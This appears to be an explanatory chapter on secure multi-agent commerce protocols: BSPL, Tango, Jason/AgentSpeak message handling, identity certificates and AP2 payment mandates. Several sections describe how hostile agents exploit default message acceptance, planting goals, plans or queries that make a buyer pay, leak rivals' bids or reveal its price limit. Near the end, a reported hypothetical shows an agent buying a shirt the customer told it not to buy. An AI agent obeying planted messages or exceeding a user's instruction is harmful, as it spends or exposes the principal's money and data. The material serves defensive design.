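*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem under the name commitment alignment. Two parties are aligned if the debtor can infer that a commitment is in force whenever the creditor can. In one example, the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive. The customer now expects delivery, but the merchant does not know about the payment. Tosca takes a protocol and a set of commitments and generates extra messages to pass on the missing facts, such as a message from the customer telling the merchant about the payment.

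Forwarding would let seller A find out that its notice arrived on day seven, but the designer would still have to decide in advance which date counts. It could be the date of receipt or a carrier's timestamp. Seller A could easily falsify a date that it writes into its own message.

The record also covers only messages. In Cupid, a shipment notice discharges seller A's commitment even if the crate is empty. The designer can reduce this risk by making discharge of the commitment depend on a message from someone with less reason to lie, such as a delivery receipt from an independent carrier.

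An arbiter settling a dispute can check a signed offer and a bank's record of the payment, but no document proves that a message never arrived. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore does not treat insufficient evidence on its own as a violation. It marks a record "expired" if the record is still unresolved when its deadline or validity period ends. Cupid also uses "expired", but for a buyer's failure to pay in time. Programs that exchange such labels need to agree first on what they mean.

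If the buyer waits for the deadline, it may lose its production slot. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) describes how to detect sooner that a debtor has given up, by monitoring whether its actions still fit a plan for reaching the promised result. The buyer would have to observe seller A's factory to do this. Progress reports are a weak substitute because a dishonest seller can invent them.

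### Flexible Purchase, a protocol without a fixed order

Singh's Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) specifies what an agent must know before it can send a message, and leaves out the order of messages. Researchers call the result an information protocol. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, introduce the idea with a small example called Flexible Purchase:

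```
Flexible Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out item, out status, out paid

  Buyer -> Seller: Request[out ID key, out item]
  Seller -> Buyer: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out status]
  Buyer -> Seller: Payment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
}
```

Each name in brackets is a parameter, which stands for one piece of information. "In" means the sender must already know the value from messages it has sent or received. "Out" means the sender must not know the value yet and supplies one by sending the message. The ID is the key, which distinguishes one purchase from another. Within one purchase, every other parameter can have only one value. A purchase is complete when all the parameters in the third line have values.

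Suppose the buyer sends Request[42, boards]. It now knows the ID and the item, so it may send Payment[42, boards, 88] at once or wait for the shipment. The payment can safely arrive before the request because it also contains the ID and the item, which are all that seller A needs to know before it may ship. The request then adds no new information when it arrives. Payment and shipment may also cross in transit, because neither supplies information that the other requires.

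Duplicate messages don't corrupt the record, for a similar reason. A second copy of Payment[42, boards, 88] repeats values that seller A has already recorded, so a buyer who suspects that a message got lost can send it again. But if seller A's code dispatches a batch every time a payment message arrives, two copies will trigger two batches. The code should act only when a message changes the record.

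BSPL can also make two messages mutually exclusive. If Accept and Reject have the same "out" parameter, a buyer who has sent one knows the parameter's value and may no longer send the other.

Flexible Purchase does not specify a price, so the buyer alone sets the value of "paid", and a payment of 1 would comply with the protocol. To support seller A's promise, the designer would have to add an offer message that states a price. The commitment would then determine whether the buyer has paid enough.

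### Finding faults with Tango

Before anyone writes an agent, a designer can check a BSPL protocol with a tool called Tango. It tests for two properties:

- **Safety:** no run of the protocol can produce two values for the same parameter.
- **Liveness:** every run can continue until the purchase is complete.

Tango has to account for every order in which the agents might send and receive messages. Even Flexible Purchase, with three messages, has 12 complete runs. These differ only in the order of events that do not affect each other, so Tango checks just one. This shortcut saves more work on larger protocols. For Azorus, Chopra and colleagues use a purchase protocol with six messages and a bank, which has 658 complete runs.

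The *Toolsuite* paper also gives a faulty version of Flexible Purchase, in which the shipment supplies "paid" where it should supply "status":

```
Seller -> Buyer: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
```

This one word makes the protocol neither live nor safe, and Tango gives an example of each failure. In the liveness example, the buyer sends the request and the payment, and the seller receives both. The seller now knows the value of "paid", so it may no longer send a shipment that would supply that value. No one can send another message, and "status" has no value, so the purchase can never be complete.

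In the safety example, the seller has received the request but not yet the payment when it sends the shipment. Both sides have now supplied a value for "paid", and the values may differ. A tester who delivered one message at a time would not find this fault, because it appears only when messages cross in transit. Each check took less than two milliseconds.

Both agents in that example followed the protocol exactly. Safety therefore guarantees that agents which obey the rules cannot contradict each other by accident. Designers can easily lose safety when they make a protocol more flexible. In *Orpheus*, Baldoni, Christie and colleagues modify a protocol for online sales so that the merchant may send goods before the customer accepts the quote. The customer can then reject the quote while the merchant is issuing a receipt, and each message sets the parameter that marks the sale as done. Removing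 that parameter from the rejection repairs the protocol.

### The case for state machines and message sequences

Most programmers would draw the purchase as a state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows labeled with messages. FIPA drew its protocols as sequence diagrams, which show the messages between participants in order from top to bottom. Singh objects that a state machine specifies only the order of its message types. A designer could replace "accept" with any other label and the machine would work as before.

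Fixing the order of messages also causes trouble between independent parties. If the buyer pays and the seller ships before either hears from the other, they have taken different transitions out of the same state. The designer must either add states for every such case or make one side wait.

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a current example, describes an online checkout through data formats, prose and sample exchanges. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) rewrites the checkout as a formal protocol and identifies an unstated assumption that the buyer's agent waits for a reply before sending its next instruction. If the agent changes an order from 500 boards to 50 and confirms the purchase without waiting, the confirmation could arrive first, and the merchant may process an order for 500.

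*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020) compares BSPL with four other notations. Scribble, for example, describes protocols as sequences and assumes that messages between any two parties arrive in the order sent. HAPN uses nested state machines and assumes that sender and receiver act synchronously. The paper concludes that several of the notations do not meet the needs of a decentralised system. However, Singh invented BSPL, and he and his co-authors chose criteria that favour flexibility. They deliberately gave little weight to popularity and available tools, which matter a great deal to a company that has to find programmers.

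The older notations have a good case on those grounds. A purchasing manager or a lawyer can read a sequence diagram and notice that payment comes before inspection. A state machine is also easy to monitor, because a program can store the current state and check whether an arrow for the next message leads out of that state. Diagrams can also be formal. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) uses charts with a precise mathematical meaning and derives each agent's program from the chart of the whole system.

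A fixed order can also protect the buyer, for instance by preventing its agent from paying before it has a shipment notice. BSPL can impose this order too, if the designer adds "in status" to the payment message.

A state machine with time limits is a reasonable way to specify a purchase between two parties whose connection preserves the order of messages. It becomes much less convenient when a bank and a carrier also take part, because even if each connection keeps its own messages in order, nothing determines whether the bank's message reaches the seller before the carrier's.

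### From specification to agent code

In ordinary agent code, a programmer writes a handler for each incoming message. Baldoni and colleagues illustrate a problem with this approach using a packer who needs both a wrapped item and an address label. Either can arrive last, so the programmer has to write a handler for each case. Both handlers contain the same decision, and the programmer has to repeat any change to one in the other.

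Kiko, a toolkit for Python, replaces the handlers with an adapter, a layer of software between the network and the agent's decisions. The adapter records messages in whatever order they arrive, uses the protocol to work out which messages the agent may send next, and presents these as partly completed forms. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, the buyer's code runs at five every afternoon and fills in the amount on the payment form for each order whose shipment has arrived.

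Orpheus does the same for Jason, a widely used version of the BDI language AgentSpeak. To send a quote, the agent's plan checks with the adapter whether a quote is enabled, completes it by choosing a price, and attempts to send it. The programmer writes the code that chooses the price, and Orpheus generates the rest from the protocol. If a plan attempts to accept and reject the same quote, the adapter sends neither message. Mistakes in the plans can be hard to find, though. A plan that omits one of a message's parameters will never run, and the programmer gets no warning.

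Azorus adds commitments to Orpheus, so a plan can depend on what the agent has committed to do. For example, if the buyer has paid in time, the seller's agent ships the goods if they are in stock and refunds the money if they are not. The offer that commits the seller to ship also commits it to give a refund within two time units if it violates that first commitment. A plan can also find the commitments that the seller will violate within the next ten time units unless it acts, and handle those orders first.

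Chopra and colleagues show why an agent needs both a protocol and commitments. A seller's agent that checks only whether a payment has arrived will ship even if the payment came after its offer expired. An agent that reasons about commitments without a protocol may send both the goods and the refund. The Azorus protocol prevents this because the goods and refund messages supply the same parameter.

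*Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) lets a programmer write an agent without deciding how it will communicate with other agents. The designer lists the actions open to each party, which actions conflict, and who has authority over each piece of information. Suppose seller A has authority over the price. If the buyer tries to accept at 84 while seller A is quoting 88, the quote succeeds and the acceptance fails, and the buyer may accept again at 88. According to the paper, the same agent code can run on a shared database or over direct messages. When it uses messages, the buyer's adapter requests seller A's approval before it sets a price.

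A shared database removes disagreements about who has received what, but strangers have to trust whoever runs it. Its rules also affect the bargaining. If the database settles actions in batches, it may let participants see the ones still waiting. Chopra and colleagues warn that in financial markets, those with priority could use this information to trade ahead of others.

In *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026), agents that run on language models exchange queries over a shared graph of facts about industrial equipment, and each message creates a commitment. An agent that reports a result commits to that result being in the graph, and the receiver can check this by running the query again. This works well for the maintenance department of one company, but the circuit-board market has no shared graph that records what is really in seller A's warehouse.

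Most of the evidence for these toolkits comes from their own designers' worked examples, which compare short pieces of code written with and without the tool. The Peach adapters are prototypes, but they have passed one test with software from outside the laboratory, in which Christie and colleagues used a translator to connect a Peach buyer to a sample merchant that Google had built for UCP. A programmer can therefore adopt a formal protocol without persuading every seller to do the same.

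### What a partner can still do

Liveness guarantees that the agents can finish a purchase, but not that they will. Suppose seller A's programmer writes an agent that ships only after payment, and the buyer's programmer writes one that pays only after shipment. Both agents comply with a live protocol, but they wait for each other until the offer expires. Chopra and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, since agents are free to send nothing. They suggest that a buyer might go first if it trusts the seller or the sum is small. The buyer's programmer has to turn this into a rule, such as a limit on how much the agent may pay in advance to a seller it has never used.

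A partner may also write its own software and bypass the adapter. The 2020 comparison of protocol languages excludes this case by assuming that agents never send incorrect messages, even without a filter to stop them, but nothing guarantees this in an open market.

The buyer still has some protection from its own adapter, which compares each incoming message with the buyer's record. In the first version of the circuit-board market, seller C bid 65 and later demanded 110. With a BSPL protocol that includes a price, the buyer's adapter would refuse a second offer for order 42 at a different price. Seller C could then offer 110 under a new order, 43, which complies with the protocol. The buyer could prove that seller C had abandoned order 42, but it still wouldn't have the boards.

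The check fails when a seller tells different parties conflicting things. Seller A could tell the buyer that order 42 has shipped and tell the carrier that the buyer has cancelled it. Each message is consistent with its recipient's record, so the recipient's adapter accepts it.

The forwarding messages that keep commitments aligned create another way to cheat. In the escrow example by King and colleagues, the escrow service can learn about a delivery from the carrier or from the merchant, who passes on the carrier's notice. A dishonest merchant could pass on a notice that the carrier never sent. The escrow service would conclude that the merchant had kept its promise and would owe the merchant the customer's money. The programmer should make the service accept such a notice only if it comes directly from the carrier or has the carrier's signature.

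Silence is harder to deal with, because a payment that is late looks the same as one that the buyer never sent. The standard internet protocol TCP resends data that gets lost on the way, but it cannot help if the other agent sent nothing. Mandrake, another toolkit from the same group, lets programmers write reminders into the agent. In its example, a seller who has shipped reminds the buyer every day until the payment arrives or it has sent five reminders. A buyer who has paid seller A could use the same kind of rule:

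```
- action: remind Seller of Payment until Shipment
  when: 0 0 * * *
  max tries: 5
```

The second line means midnight every day. Each reminder is another copy of the payment message, so it does no harm if the original arrived, provided the buyer's program does not transfer the money again.

The rule stops after five reminders, and the programmer has to decide what happens next. A deadline in the commitment fixes when the agent claims a refund or orders from seller B. By then seller A's boards may be on their way, so ordering from seller B could leave the buyer with two batches. If the protocol let the buyer cancel by supplying the shipment's "status" itself, Tango would report it as unsafe, because the buyer could cancel while seller A was shipping. The buyer's agent can therefore only request a cancellation, and it needs another deadline in case seller A does not reply.

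## Programming an agent to handle messages from strangers

A protocol limits which messages seller A may send, and commitments determine what seller A owes as a result. The buyer's programmer still has to decide whether the agent should believe a message, act on it or discard it. AgentSpeak, the BDI language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is a good worked example because researchers have defined exactly how an AgentSpeak agent processes a message. Its interpreter, Jason, is open source and written in Java.

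An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs and a library of plans. The buyer's agent might have this plan:

```
+in_stock(Part, N)[source(S)] : need(Part, Q) & N >= Q
  <- !get_quote(S, Part, Q).
```

The plan starts with its trigger, where the plus sign means that the agent has just acquired a belief. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The condition after the colon, called the context, must follow from the agent's current beliefs. The body after the arrow lists what the agent does, and the exclamation mark introduces a goal. When the buyer hears from S that enough boards are in stock, it tries to get a quote from S.

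### From the mailbox to a plan

Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, describe an AgentSpeak agent as repeating a cycle of nine steps. Suppose the buyer needs 500 boards and seller A sends it a tell message with the content in_stock(board7, 500). The buyer's agent goes through these steps:

1. It takes one message from its mailbox. If the message is acceptable, it stores the content as a belief and records an event for the new belief.
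2. It selects an event to deal with.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger matches the event, here the plan above.
4. It keeps those whose context is true.
5. It selects one of them.
6. It adds that plan to its intentions.
7. It selects an intention.
8. It executes the next step of that intention, here adopting the goal of getting a quote.
9. It clears away anything it has finished.

The programmer can replace the functions that select messages, events, plans and intentions. Jason's default functions take whatever is first in the queue, which a hostile agent can exploit. The buyer processes one message per cycle, so a rival that sends it ten thousand messages just before a deadline can stop it from reading honest bids in time. A selection function that takes messages from known sellers first is a better remedy than rejecting the junk, which does not solve the problem because the agent still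 has to take each message out of the mailbox.

### Storing a claim with its source

Write ⟨m, s, tell, b⟩ for a tell message with identifier m, sender s and content b. The rule for a message that is not a reply to a question has two cases:

- If SocAcc(s, tell, b) is true, the agent adds b[s] to its beliefs and +b[s] to its events.
- If SocAcc(s, tell, b) is false, the agent deletes the message and changes nothing else.

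SocAcc, short for "socially acceptable", is a function that takes the sender, the performative and the content, and returns true or false. The source annotation [s] records where the belief came from. Jason writes it as [source(seller_a)] for a belief from seller_a, [source(percept)] for what the agent perceives, and [source(self)] for beliefs that the agent's own plans add.

A plan can require particular sources. If its context asks for two, the belief must carry both annotations. If it asks for none, any source will do, and this is where a programmer can easily make an expensive mistake:

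```
+delivered(Id) <- !pay(Id).
```

With this plan, the buyer pays as soon as any agent tells it that the goods have arrived, and the seller has a reason to say so even if they haven't. Changing the trigger to `+delivered(Id)[source(percept)]` makes the buyer wait until its own equipment, such as a scanner at the loading dock, registers the crate. Requiring reports from two other agents would be weaker, since the same owner may control both.

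Senders can also withdraw what they said. An untell message removes the sender's annotation from a belief and deletes the belief if no other source remains. Seller C could therefore bid 65, win the order and then delete the buyer's record of the bid. To prevent this, the buyer's program should copy any statement it may need later into a belief of its own.

### What Jason accepts by default

Vieira and colleagues leave the definition of SocAcc to the agent's designer. They suggest that the function might check whether the sender of a tell is a relevant source, and whether the sender of a request has any power over the agent. Jason implements SocAcc as a Java method that programmers can override. The default version in the *Jason* manual for release 0.9.5 (Bordini and Hübner, 2007) returns true for every message, under the comment "docile and benevolent agent". Jason's current tutorial demonstrates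 the same behaviour with an agent called bob, which has an empty program but still stores another agent's greeting as a belief.

This default does limited harm for tell messages, because the belief is labelled with its sender's name and the programmer can write plans that take the sender into account. Other performatives give a stranger more influence over the agent.

An achieve message gives the receiver a new goal. Suppose the buyer's programmer has written a plan for paying suppliers:

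```
+!pay(Seller, Amount) <- transfer(Seller, Amount).
```

Suppose a buyer agent has a plan with the trigger +!pay(Seller, Amount), which its programmer meant for the agent's other plans to use. If seller C sends an achieve message with the content pay(seller_c, 110), the buyer adopts the goal, finds this plan and transfers the money. Vieira and colleagues argue that accepting such messages leaves an agent autonomous, because its own plans determine how it responds to the goal, and one of them could refuse. They are right, but a programmer who never expected the request will not have written a plan to refuse it. According to Jason's documentation, the interpreter marks a goal from outside with its sender, so the programmer can prevent the payment by changing the trigger to +!pay(Seller, Amount)[source(self)].

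A tell-how message adds a plan to the receiver's library. Seller C might send this one:

```
+propose(Id, Price, Days)[source(S)]
  <- .send(seller_c, tell, rival_bid(S, Price)).
```

If the buyer's own program stores bids without reacting to them individually, the new plan is the only one that matches the arrival of a bid, so the buyer will forward every competitor's price to seller C. In the formal semantics, plans do not carry a source, so the agent cannot distinguish plans that came from outside from its own, although Jason can record the source in a plan's label. An untell-how message deletes plans.

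Questions are also a risk, because an agent that accepts an ask message answers it automatically. If the buyer's beliefs include max_price(120), seller C can learn the most the buyer will pay just by asking for max_price(X). It can also send an ask-how message to obtain the plans the buyer uses to choose a winner.

The obvious remedy is a stricter SocAcc. Bordini, Hübner and Vieira (2006), in *Multi-Agent Programming Languages, Platforms and Applications*, describe an airport staffed by robots. The luggage robot accepts only achieve messages, and only from senders whose names begin with "mds", the prefix of the security robots. In an open system, however, an outsider could pass this check by registering as "mds99". The luggage robot would also ignore all tell messages from genuine security robots.

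A filter for the buyer could look like this, where "sellers" is a list of names that the programmer maintains:

```java
public boolean socAcc(Message m) {
  return m.getIlForce().equals("tell")
      && sellers.contains(m.getSender());
}
```

It keeps out goals, plans, questions and withdrawals, even from listed sellers. A seller would have to send a question about the specification as the content of a tell, and the programmer would have to write a plan to answer it.

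The filter could also interfere with the buyer's own questions. In the formal semantics, a plan that asks a question stops until the reply arrives, and a negative reply takes the form of an untell. The filter would discard that reply, and the plan would wait forever. The filter should therefore let in untell messages only when they answer a question the buyer has asked, because letting in all of them would allow sellers to erase their bids again. A plan also waits forever if the other agent never answers, though the buyer's other plans carry on. Jason's release notes (2024) describe a time limit, under which a goal marked [hard_deadline(3000)] fails if the agent has not achieved it within three seconds. The programmer can write a plan for that failure.

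### What the rules guarantee

The rules determine how an AgentSpeak agent's beliefs, goals and plans change when it receives a message, given its program and its SocAcc function. They do not guarantee that the sender is honest, competent or even the agent it appears to be. After processing seller A's message, the buyer holds the belief in_stock(board7, 500)[source(seller_a)] whether or not the boards are in stock.

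Vieira and colleagues claim that this makes their semantics checkable, unlike KQML's and FIPA's, because a tester can look up what the agent believes and prove how a given program will behave. They acknowledge that, as a result, the semantics formally covers only AgentSpeak agents, though designers of other agent languages could borrow the ideas.

Their example proof concerns two agents that need to share a belief, meaning that each holds it and believes that the other does too. Both agents have the same three plans, and the proof shows that they will come to share the belief. It assumes that the agents accept each other's messages, that each eventually deals with every event and intention, and that no other plan interferes, for example by deleting the belief. The buyer's programmer can establish that these assumptions hold for the buyer, but not for seller C, whose code is hidden.

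These plans would also be dangerous in the circuit-board market. When an agent receives a request to share a belief it does not yet hold, it adds the belief with itself as the source. Seller A could ask the buyer to share the belief that 500 boards are in stock. The buyer would then hold the seller's claim as its own conclusion, and the claim would pass any later check for [source(self)]. Source annotations are therefore reliable only if the plans that copy beliefs are reliable too.

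Even among Jason agents, the guarantee depends on the configuration. According to Jason's release notes, programmers can, since version 2.0, substitute their own file of plans for processing messages. Anyone checking an agent therefore needs to inspect that file as well as the agent's program.

Jason's default set-up is also inadequate for an open market, because it runs all agents on one computer and cannot connect them to agents not written in Jason. To overcome these limits, Jason's FAQ recommends the JADE toolkit. JADE uses FIPA's language, so Jason translates an incoming inform into a tell and an incoming request into an achieve. Unless the programmer has replaced the default SocAcc, a request from an unknown FIPA agent becomes one of the buyer's goals.

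### How often programmers leave out the checks

*Evaluation of a Conversation Management Toolkit for Multi Agent Programming* (Lillis, Collier and Jordan, 2014) describes a test of ACRE (Agent Conversation Reasoning Engine) on two groups of students. ACRE sorts an agent's messages into conversations and checks each conversation against a protocol written as a state machine. If the right agent sends the next expected message, the program receives an event showing that the conversation has advanced. Any other message causes an error event, so it cannot trigger a plan meant for a valid message.

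The students had three hours to write an agent for a trading game. Their agent had to open an account with a banker, trade shares through a stockbroker, take tips from a "guru", buy properties from an auctioneer and sell them to bidders. The researchers supplied all the other agents, along with protocol diagrams. They randomly assigned students to work with or without ACRE. Everyone used AF-AgentSpeak, a dialect inspired by Jason, in which a programmer without ACRE has to write the checks into the context of each rule.

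The first experiment took place at Fudan University in Shanghai with final-year undergraduates, and the second at University College Dublin with professional software developers on a part-time master's course. The table shows how many of the programs written without ACRE made each check:

| Check | How often the program made it | Undergraduates (20 programs) | Professionals (9 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
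| Sender | Never | 8 | 5 |
| Sender | Sometimes | 6 | 0 |
| Sender | Always | 6 | 4 |
| Message order | Never | 11 | 7 |
| Message order | Sometimes | 6 | 2 |
| Message order | Always | 3 | 0 |

None of the 29 programs always checked both the sender and the order of messages. A program that does not check senders will buy whatever shares a stranger recommends in a message that looks like one of the guru's tips. If it doesn't check the order of messages either, a stranger can make it believe it has bought shares it never agreed to buy. Many of the students who did check senders, including all four professionals, wrote a fixed name into every rule. Those rules would stop working if a second stockbroker joined the game.

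The samples were small, and none of the participants had used an agent language before the course. The professionals had only a week of classes and took the test on the fifth day. The supplied agents behaved perfectly, so a missing check did no harm, and nobody had asked the students to write code for a more open system. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments how often such gaps occur in commercial software, but they do show that experienced developers may leave out the checks when they test only with well-behaved partners, which is how most people first test an agent.

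ACRE's users could not make these mistakes, because the tool does the checking. They completed slightly fewer protocols on average than the other participants (5.4 against 5.9 in Shanghai, and 4.4 against 4.7 in Dublin), but neither difference was statistically significant. The Shanghai students who used ACRE wrote significantly less code per protocol, about 18 lines instead of 27, but the professionals wrote slightly more with it than without.

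### Repairing a contract net

Lillis and colleagues found the same gap in code by experts. The textbook on Jason by the interpreter's developers includes a contract net. The plan that picks the winner collects the bids with this line:

```
.findall(offer(O,A), propose(CNPId,O)[source(A)], L)
```

The variable A matches any source, so the plan also counts a bid from an agent that never received the call. This was harmless in the book's example, a closed system in which all the other agents were supposed to bid. The book's code does track the stage of each conversation, which most of the students' programs did not do consistently.

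Lillis and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say SocAcc is too coarse to stop an agent that is taking part in one contract net from bidding in another. The function receives the message's content, so it could look up the order number. But the programmer would then have to track each order's progress in Java, separately from the plans that handle it. It is simpler to put these checks in the plans themselves.

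The version below is for the circuit-board buyer, who wants 500 boards within 28 days and will pay at most 120 for the batch:

```
max_price(120).

+!buy(Id, Sellers)[source(self)]
  :  not state(Id, _)[source(self)]
  <- for ( .member(S, Sellers) ) { +invited(Id, S); }
     +state(Id, open);
     .send(Sellers, tell, cfp(Id, board7, 500));
     .wait(60000);
     -state(Id, open);
     +state(Id, closed);
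     !award(Id).

@bid[atomic]
+propose(Id, Price, Days)[source(S)]
  :  invited(Id, S)[source(self)] &
     state(Id, open)[source(self)] &
     not bid(Id, S, _, _)[source(self)] &
     .number(Price) & .number(Days) &
     max_price(Max)[source(self)] &
     Price > 0 & Price <= Max &
     Days >= 0 & Days <= 28
  <- +bid(Id, S, Price, Days).

+propose(Id, Price, Days)[source(S)]
  <- -propose(Id, Price, Days)[source(S)].

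@award[atomic]
+!award(Id)[source(self)]
  :  bid(Id, _, _, _)[source(self)]
  <- .findall(offer(P, D, S),
              bid(Id, S, P, D)[source(self)], Bids);
     .min(Bids, offer(Price, Days, Winner));
     +awarded(Id, Winner, Price, Days);
     .send(Winner, tell, accept(Id, Price, Days)).
```

The buy plan records which sellers it is inviting, opens the order, sends the call and waits 60 seconds before closing the order and choosing a winner. Because it doesn't wait for every reply, a silent seller cannot hold up the purchase. When a bid arrives, Jason tries the plan labelled "bid" first. If the bid fails any of that plan's checks, the next plan deletes it. Once Jason starts a plan labelled "atomic", it finishes that plan before running any other.

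| Check | Condition in the plan | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | S is on the list of sellers invited for this order | Bids from outsiders, and from sellers that the buyer invited only for another order |
| Conversation | The order number in the bid belongs to an order that the buyer opened | Bids for orders that do not exist |
| Order of messages | The order is open, and this seller has not bid yet | Bids sent before the call, and a second bid that contradicts the first |
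| Deadline | The order is still open when the buyer processes the bid | Late bids, for example from a seller that waited to find out its rivals' prices |
| Content | The price and delivery time are numbers within set limits | A price of −5, which would otherwise beat every honest bid, and delivery next year |

All of these checks depend on the annotation [source(self)]. Without it, an uninvited seller D could tell the buyer invited(order42, seller_d). The buyer would store this as a belief, and seller D's bid would then pass the sender check. Seller C could also tell the buyer that seller B had already bid, and the buyer would reject B's real bid as a duplicate. With the annotation, the plans check only the buyer's own records. The buyer must also keep the strict SocAcc, because a stranger that can add plans to the buyer can make it write anything into those records.

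Copying each valid bid into a separate belief protects the buyer if a seller tries to withdraw its offer. The plan that deletes rejected bids saves memory and also lets the buyer react when a seller resends, at the right time, a bid that first arrived too early. Jason creates no event when an agent receives a tell whose content it already believes from the same sender, so the buyer would not react to the second bid if it had kept the first. For the same reason, every order needs a new number, and the buy plan rejects numbers that have already been used.

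The programmer still has to add a plan for when nobody makes a valid bid. Sellers that use FIPA's language also need to be told to send their bids as `inform` messages, because the basic translations listed in Jason's documentation do not include `propose`. *Jason+BSPL*, by Baldoni, Christie and colleagues, describes an adapter that can enforce the order of messages automatically, but the programmer has to set the limits on price and delivery.

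Seller C's misleading bid of 65 still passes every check, because the buyer invited it, it arrived on time, and its price is within the limits. If seller C later sends a new bid of 110, the buyer's agent deletes it because the order is closed and seller C has already bid. However, deleting the new bid doesn't make seller C deliver.

The sender check also relies on the name in the message's sender field. ACRE does not protect against forged names, and Lillis and colleagues leave that to the software that transports the messages. If seller C can send a message under seller B's name, it can enter a bid of 119 for B before B replies. The buyer would then reject B's real bid of 84 as a duplicate.

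## Identifying partners and judging their past conduct

Seller C could enter a bid as seller B because the buyer's agent relied on the name in the message's sender field. The buyer's programmer has to establish three things about any agent that makes an offer: whether it is the agent that used this name before, whom it acts for and what that owner has authorised, and how it has behaved so far. A good answer to one is little evidence about the others, since a cheat can sign its offers correctly and an agent that claims an excellent record may be using another agent's name.

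### What signatures and certificates prove

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Seller B's agent signs each message with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the buyer stores B's public key after the first order, it can tell whether a later message comes from the holder of the same private key. The agent's name can be a short fingerprint of the public key, so nobody without the private key can use it.

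This is weaker than knowing that the agent is the same. B's owner could replace the program, sell the key along with the business, or have the key stolen, and the signatures would still be valid.

At a first meeting the buyer has no stored key, so it needs a certificate, which is a statement by an authority it already trusts that a key belongs to a particular name. Website certificates tie a key to a domain name. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that such a certificate does not show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the deployment context, so that someone who takes over the operator's computers still cannot pass off different code as the developer's. The paper presents a design and leaves performance tests and experience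 in use to later work.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype directory with three levels of checking. The basic level confirms that the other agent holds valid certificates for its connection and its registered identity. The next level consults a public log that would reveal if someone had secretly altered the registration. The highest level also checks that the domain name's own records list the same key. A seller that has cheated every customer could pass all three levels, because none of them checks past conduct.

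### Recording authority for one task

A seller also needs to know whether the buyer's agent may spend its owner's money. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to record this permission, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, now develops it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats a shopping agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, so it requires deterministic code to do all the checking.

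The owner's permission takes the form of signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase that nobody has yet specified, or closed, meaning that it approves one particular purchase. An order for circuit boards would go like this:

1. The buyer's agent drafts two open mandates, for 500 boards of a given type and for a payment of at most 120. The purchasing manager reads them on a screen that no language model controls, and signs. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
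2. Seller B sends a signed checkout that states the goods and the price of 84.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a fingerprint of B's checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
4. The company that holds the buyer's payment details compares the payment mandate with the manager's limits and, if it fits, releases a credential for this payment. B compares the checkout mandate with its own checkout and with the limits on the goods.
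5. B and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The buyer's price limit goes to the payment companies and not to the seller, which helps the buyer hide the most it would pay. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments might see the limit.

The agent must not use an open mandate for another purchase unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. The specification makes the agent responsible for following this rule but also treats it as a potential attacker, so a careful payment company would keep its own count of what each mandate has paid for. Software that implements the protocol can also have gaps. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* that a researcher at Ariel University found 14 weaknesses in AP2's reference implementation, including poor checks on who receives the money.

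AP2 gives the buyer less protection than it gives the seller. As with a BSPL protocol, the buyer can prove what price a seller agreed to but cannot make the seller deliver. A mandate to buy 500 boards at up to 120 also authorizes the purchase of 500 bad boards at 119.

Banks and payment firms are testing similar checks under the name "know your agent". Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, describes two pilots. In one, an AI agent starts the payment of an invoice that the buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which works for the supplier, authenticates the agent with a protocol from Visa, and another firm, BILL, completes the payment. In the other, an agent of the Korean credit card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account in Frankfurt under a signed mandate. When it asked to exchange currency, an agent at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, verified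 its identity and compared the request with the mandate. The Kinexys agent could then execute the trade, pass it to a human or refuse. In both pilots the companies had already agreed to deal with each other. Daly considers the pilots far from having agents choose suppliers and negotiate for themselves, as the circuit-board buyer does.

### The shirt that nobody ordered

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a customer asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

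The purchase can go through because the customer gave the agent access to the shop account weeks earlier, and the agent still holds a valid access token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The token permits purchases in general, and the ban on this purchase stays in the agent provider's system. According to Fortune, a remedy needs five things: a verifiable link between the customer's account, the agent and the task; limits specific to the task; links between the companies' records; a check before each action; and records that reveal later changes. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require such agents to keep records of what they do for users, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

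A shop that required an AP2 mandate would have refused this order because the customer never signed one, but a shop that accepts the old token would have let it through. The specification also does not define how an agent turns a request into a mandate. If the agent drafts one that permits a purchase and the customer signs it without reading it, every record will show that the customer authorised the shirt. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts prove what each party saw and signed, but AP2 does not specify who bears the loss.

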